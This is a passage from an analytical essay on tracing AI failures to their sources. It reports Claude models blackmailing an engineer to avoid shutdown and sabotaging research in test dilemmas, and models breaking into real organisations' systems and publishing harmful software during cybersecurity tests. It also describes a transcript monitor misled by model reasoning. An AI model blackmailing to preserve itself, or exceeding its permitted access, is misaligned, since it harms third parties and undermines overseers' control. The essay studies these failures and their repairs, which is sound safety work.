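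Reducing one kind of failure may also expose another. MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and coordination between agents, the first two groups in MAST, but 1.56 times as many in checking the result. This may be because more of its runs got far enough for the checking to matter. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that their two changes left many failures unsolved and that success rates remained low.

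### Training on the test and training on reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started from possible sources instead of a label. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered three explanations:

- The training meant to make the models helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
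- The behaviour had carried over from other training, such as training to solve difficult tasks.
- The safety training had a gap. It consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, so a model acting as an agent fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

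| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice conversations, the user has the dilemma and the model only discusses it, whereas in the test the model has the dilemma and can act on it. Training on the advice conversations still worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like the test's. The advice-trained model also did best overall on a separate automated audit of misbehaviour, while training on dilemmas like the test's did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the warning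 sign without removing much of the problem. Anthropic had used this training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

### What the reach of a repair says about the source

A language teacher can similarly use a correction to judge whether errors share a source. If a learner practises "Can John sing?" until it is always right but still asks "Does she should leave?", the practice has corrected one sentence without changing the rule behind it. If the teacher instead explains questions with *must*, and the learner's questions with *can* and *should* improve as well, the errors probably had a common source.

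By the same reasoning, the success of the advice conversations suggests that misbehaviour in the test and in the audit had something in common, perhaps a weak grasp of why such actions are wrong. Two other results fit the third explanation, the gap in safety training. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a different name, as if the safety training applied mainly to the character called Claude. In another experiment, documents about Claude's *constitution* (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

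The subject of the advice wasn't enough by itself. The researchers normally had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When they skipped this step, the trained model still misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly better than with no extra training.

But a repair can work without addressing the source of the error. A general habit of caution would make blackmail less likely whatever its cause, much as a final check caught all kinds of errors in ChatDev. Kutasov and colleagues reject the first two explanations partly because the models continued to improve during later reinforcement learning. That training used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the improvement is weak evidence on whether training on other tasks had caused the problem. A better test would be to train the model with and without the suspected tasks.

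How broadly a repair works also depends on the model's earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that described different values, then gave both the same alignment training (training in how they should behave). The models generalised differently from it and adopted different values. A repair can also fix only part of a problem. Training on dilemmas like the test's did not improve the audit results, although the advice conversations suggest that both kinds of misbehaviour had a common source. A narrow effect is therefore weak evidence of a narrow source. A broad effect is stronger evidence of a broad source, because a repair that acted only on a narrow source would be unlikely to change so much behaviour.

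### Three sources of one set of incidents

Classifying failures by source can also affect who or what is blamed for an accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a simulated network. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

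At least three things contributed:

| Source | What went wrong | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A misconfiguration left the test connected to the internet | Isolate the test and check the isolation |
| Prompt | It said that the setting was a simulation without internet access, and didn't say which systems were off limits | Describe the setting correctly and name the permitted systems |
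| Model | It discounted evidence that the systems were real, or didn't ask whether it had permission | Train the model differently |

The misconfiguration is the easiest to establish, because engineers can inspect the connection. Anthropic believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But the misconfiguration explains only how the models reached real systems, not what they did there. In a separate incident in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given models internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still took actions outside the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs. AISI reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs.

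The false statement in the prompt gave the models a good reason to treat a realistic website as part of the exercise. It can't explain the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised that it had reached a real company. The company's name was almost the same as that of the fictional target, and the model assumed that it was part of the exercise. Anthropic reran the model from points in its transcript with one thing changed:

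| Information added | Reruns in which the model accessed the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access wasn't permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Information about permission made a large difference, while more evidence that the company was real made almost none. Labeling all four incidents "believed the setting was simulated" would have suggested the wrong repair for this model.

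Mythos 5 repeatedly called its surroundings simulated, and it clearly described new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to be real. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the copies didn't see the earlier context, which included the statement that this was a simulation. Anyone who had been told that should interpret the evidence differently, so a fairer comparison would also show the copies the original prompt.

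The reruns are better evidence. In them, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing the software. The share of reruns in which the model wrote in its reasoning that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. Its stated belief therefore doesn't explain its actions very well. A line explicitly stating that the system was on the public internet did stop the model from taking its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

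There may have been a fourth source, a tendency to continue what the model was already doing. A reminder of which systems were permitted stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI found a similar gap between what the model said and what it did (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They recreated their incident in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the test. With enough of these edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the other six models tested also frequently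 attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm.

### How Anthropic changed its verdict

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, first classified the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (a *harness* is the software that runs a test). The models had been told that they had no internet access, and the company thought it arguably reasonable for them to conclude that everything was simulated. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) instead described a failure of operational security together with two alignment issues.

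In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned and identified two issues, biased reasoning and recklessness. It had new evidence about the models, mainly from rereading their reasoning, questioning them at different points and rerunning edited transcripts, while the known facts about the network had hardly changed. Anthropic acknowledged that in July it had made claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. These suggested that Mythos 5 might have had doubts it didn't express, but their output can be made up, and Anthropic treats this evidence as weak.

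Anthropic's verdict is fairly narrow. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. It was also judging its own models, and has arranged for METR, an evaluation organisation, to investigate independently.

An internal research model that stopped its attack after recognising a real company may have done so by chance, much as a learner makes a slip. In July, Anthropic had taken the stop as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but when it reran the model from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

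Anthropic also ranked the incidents differently depending on what it was judging. In its July report, it judged Opus 4.7's break-in, which exposed several hundred rows of a company's data, to have had the most serious impact. In September, it was most concerned about the Mythos 5 incident because of what that incident revealed about the model.

A judge model used to classify incidents can be misled by the reasoning of the model it is judging. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as unreal. An evaluator can therefore have a judge label the actions with and without the reasoning, and read the cases where the labels differ.

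### What a different weighting would imply

The tests need to be isolated in any case, and someone who mainly blamed the misconfiguration would expect that to end the problem. But isolation wouldn't help when a model has internet access for a good reason, as in AISI's test. Someone who mainly blamed the prompt would state clearly which systems are permitted. Judging by the reruns, this would help a great deal with Opus 4.7 but less with Mythos 5, which often ignored such a reminder after a few turns.

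If the model is an important source of the error, it should misbehave in other settings too, and other models should behave differently in the same setting. Anthropic tested both predictions in simulations. In programming and data tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, Mythos 5 tried to get past the limits of its environment in 59% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did. In a recreation of the original kind of test, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Claude Opus 5.

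These results support Anthropic's verdict, but the percentages may not apply to real systems. In every harmful run of the recreated test, the model had concluded that at least part of the setting was fake, and this time it was right. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the reruns by Järviniemi and colleagues, but they think it may have behaved better partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested.

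The weights needn't add up to 100%. Either an isolated network or a more careful model would have prevented the harm, just as correcting either of two mistakes would have saved the invoice run. An analyst can record all the sources, with the evidence and a repair for each, and leave blame to whoever has to assign it.

Anthropic also looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training and found no single root cause, but it did find a repair. During development, the company had tried some training tasks that reward a model for stopping when it meets a legitimate obstacle. It released a version trained without them, partly because employees found that version more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers started from a point midway through the model's training, when its average score for biased reasoning was about 5.2 on a scale from 1 to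 10, where 10 is worst. Training from there with a wider range of alignment tasks lowered the score to about 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Leaving the tasks out can't have created the bias, because it was already there at the midpoint and weakened in both versions, but the omission probably left more of it in place.
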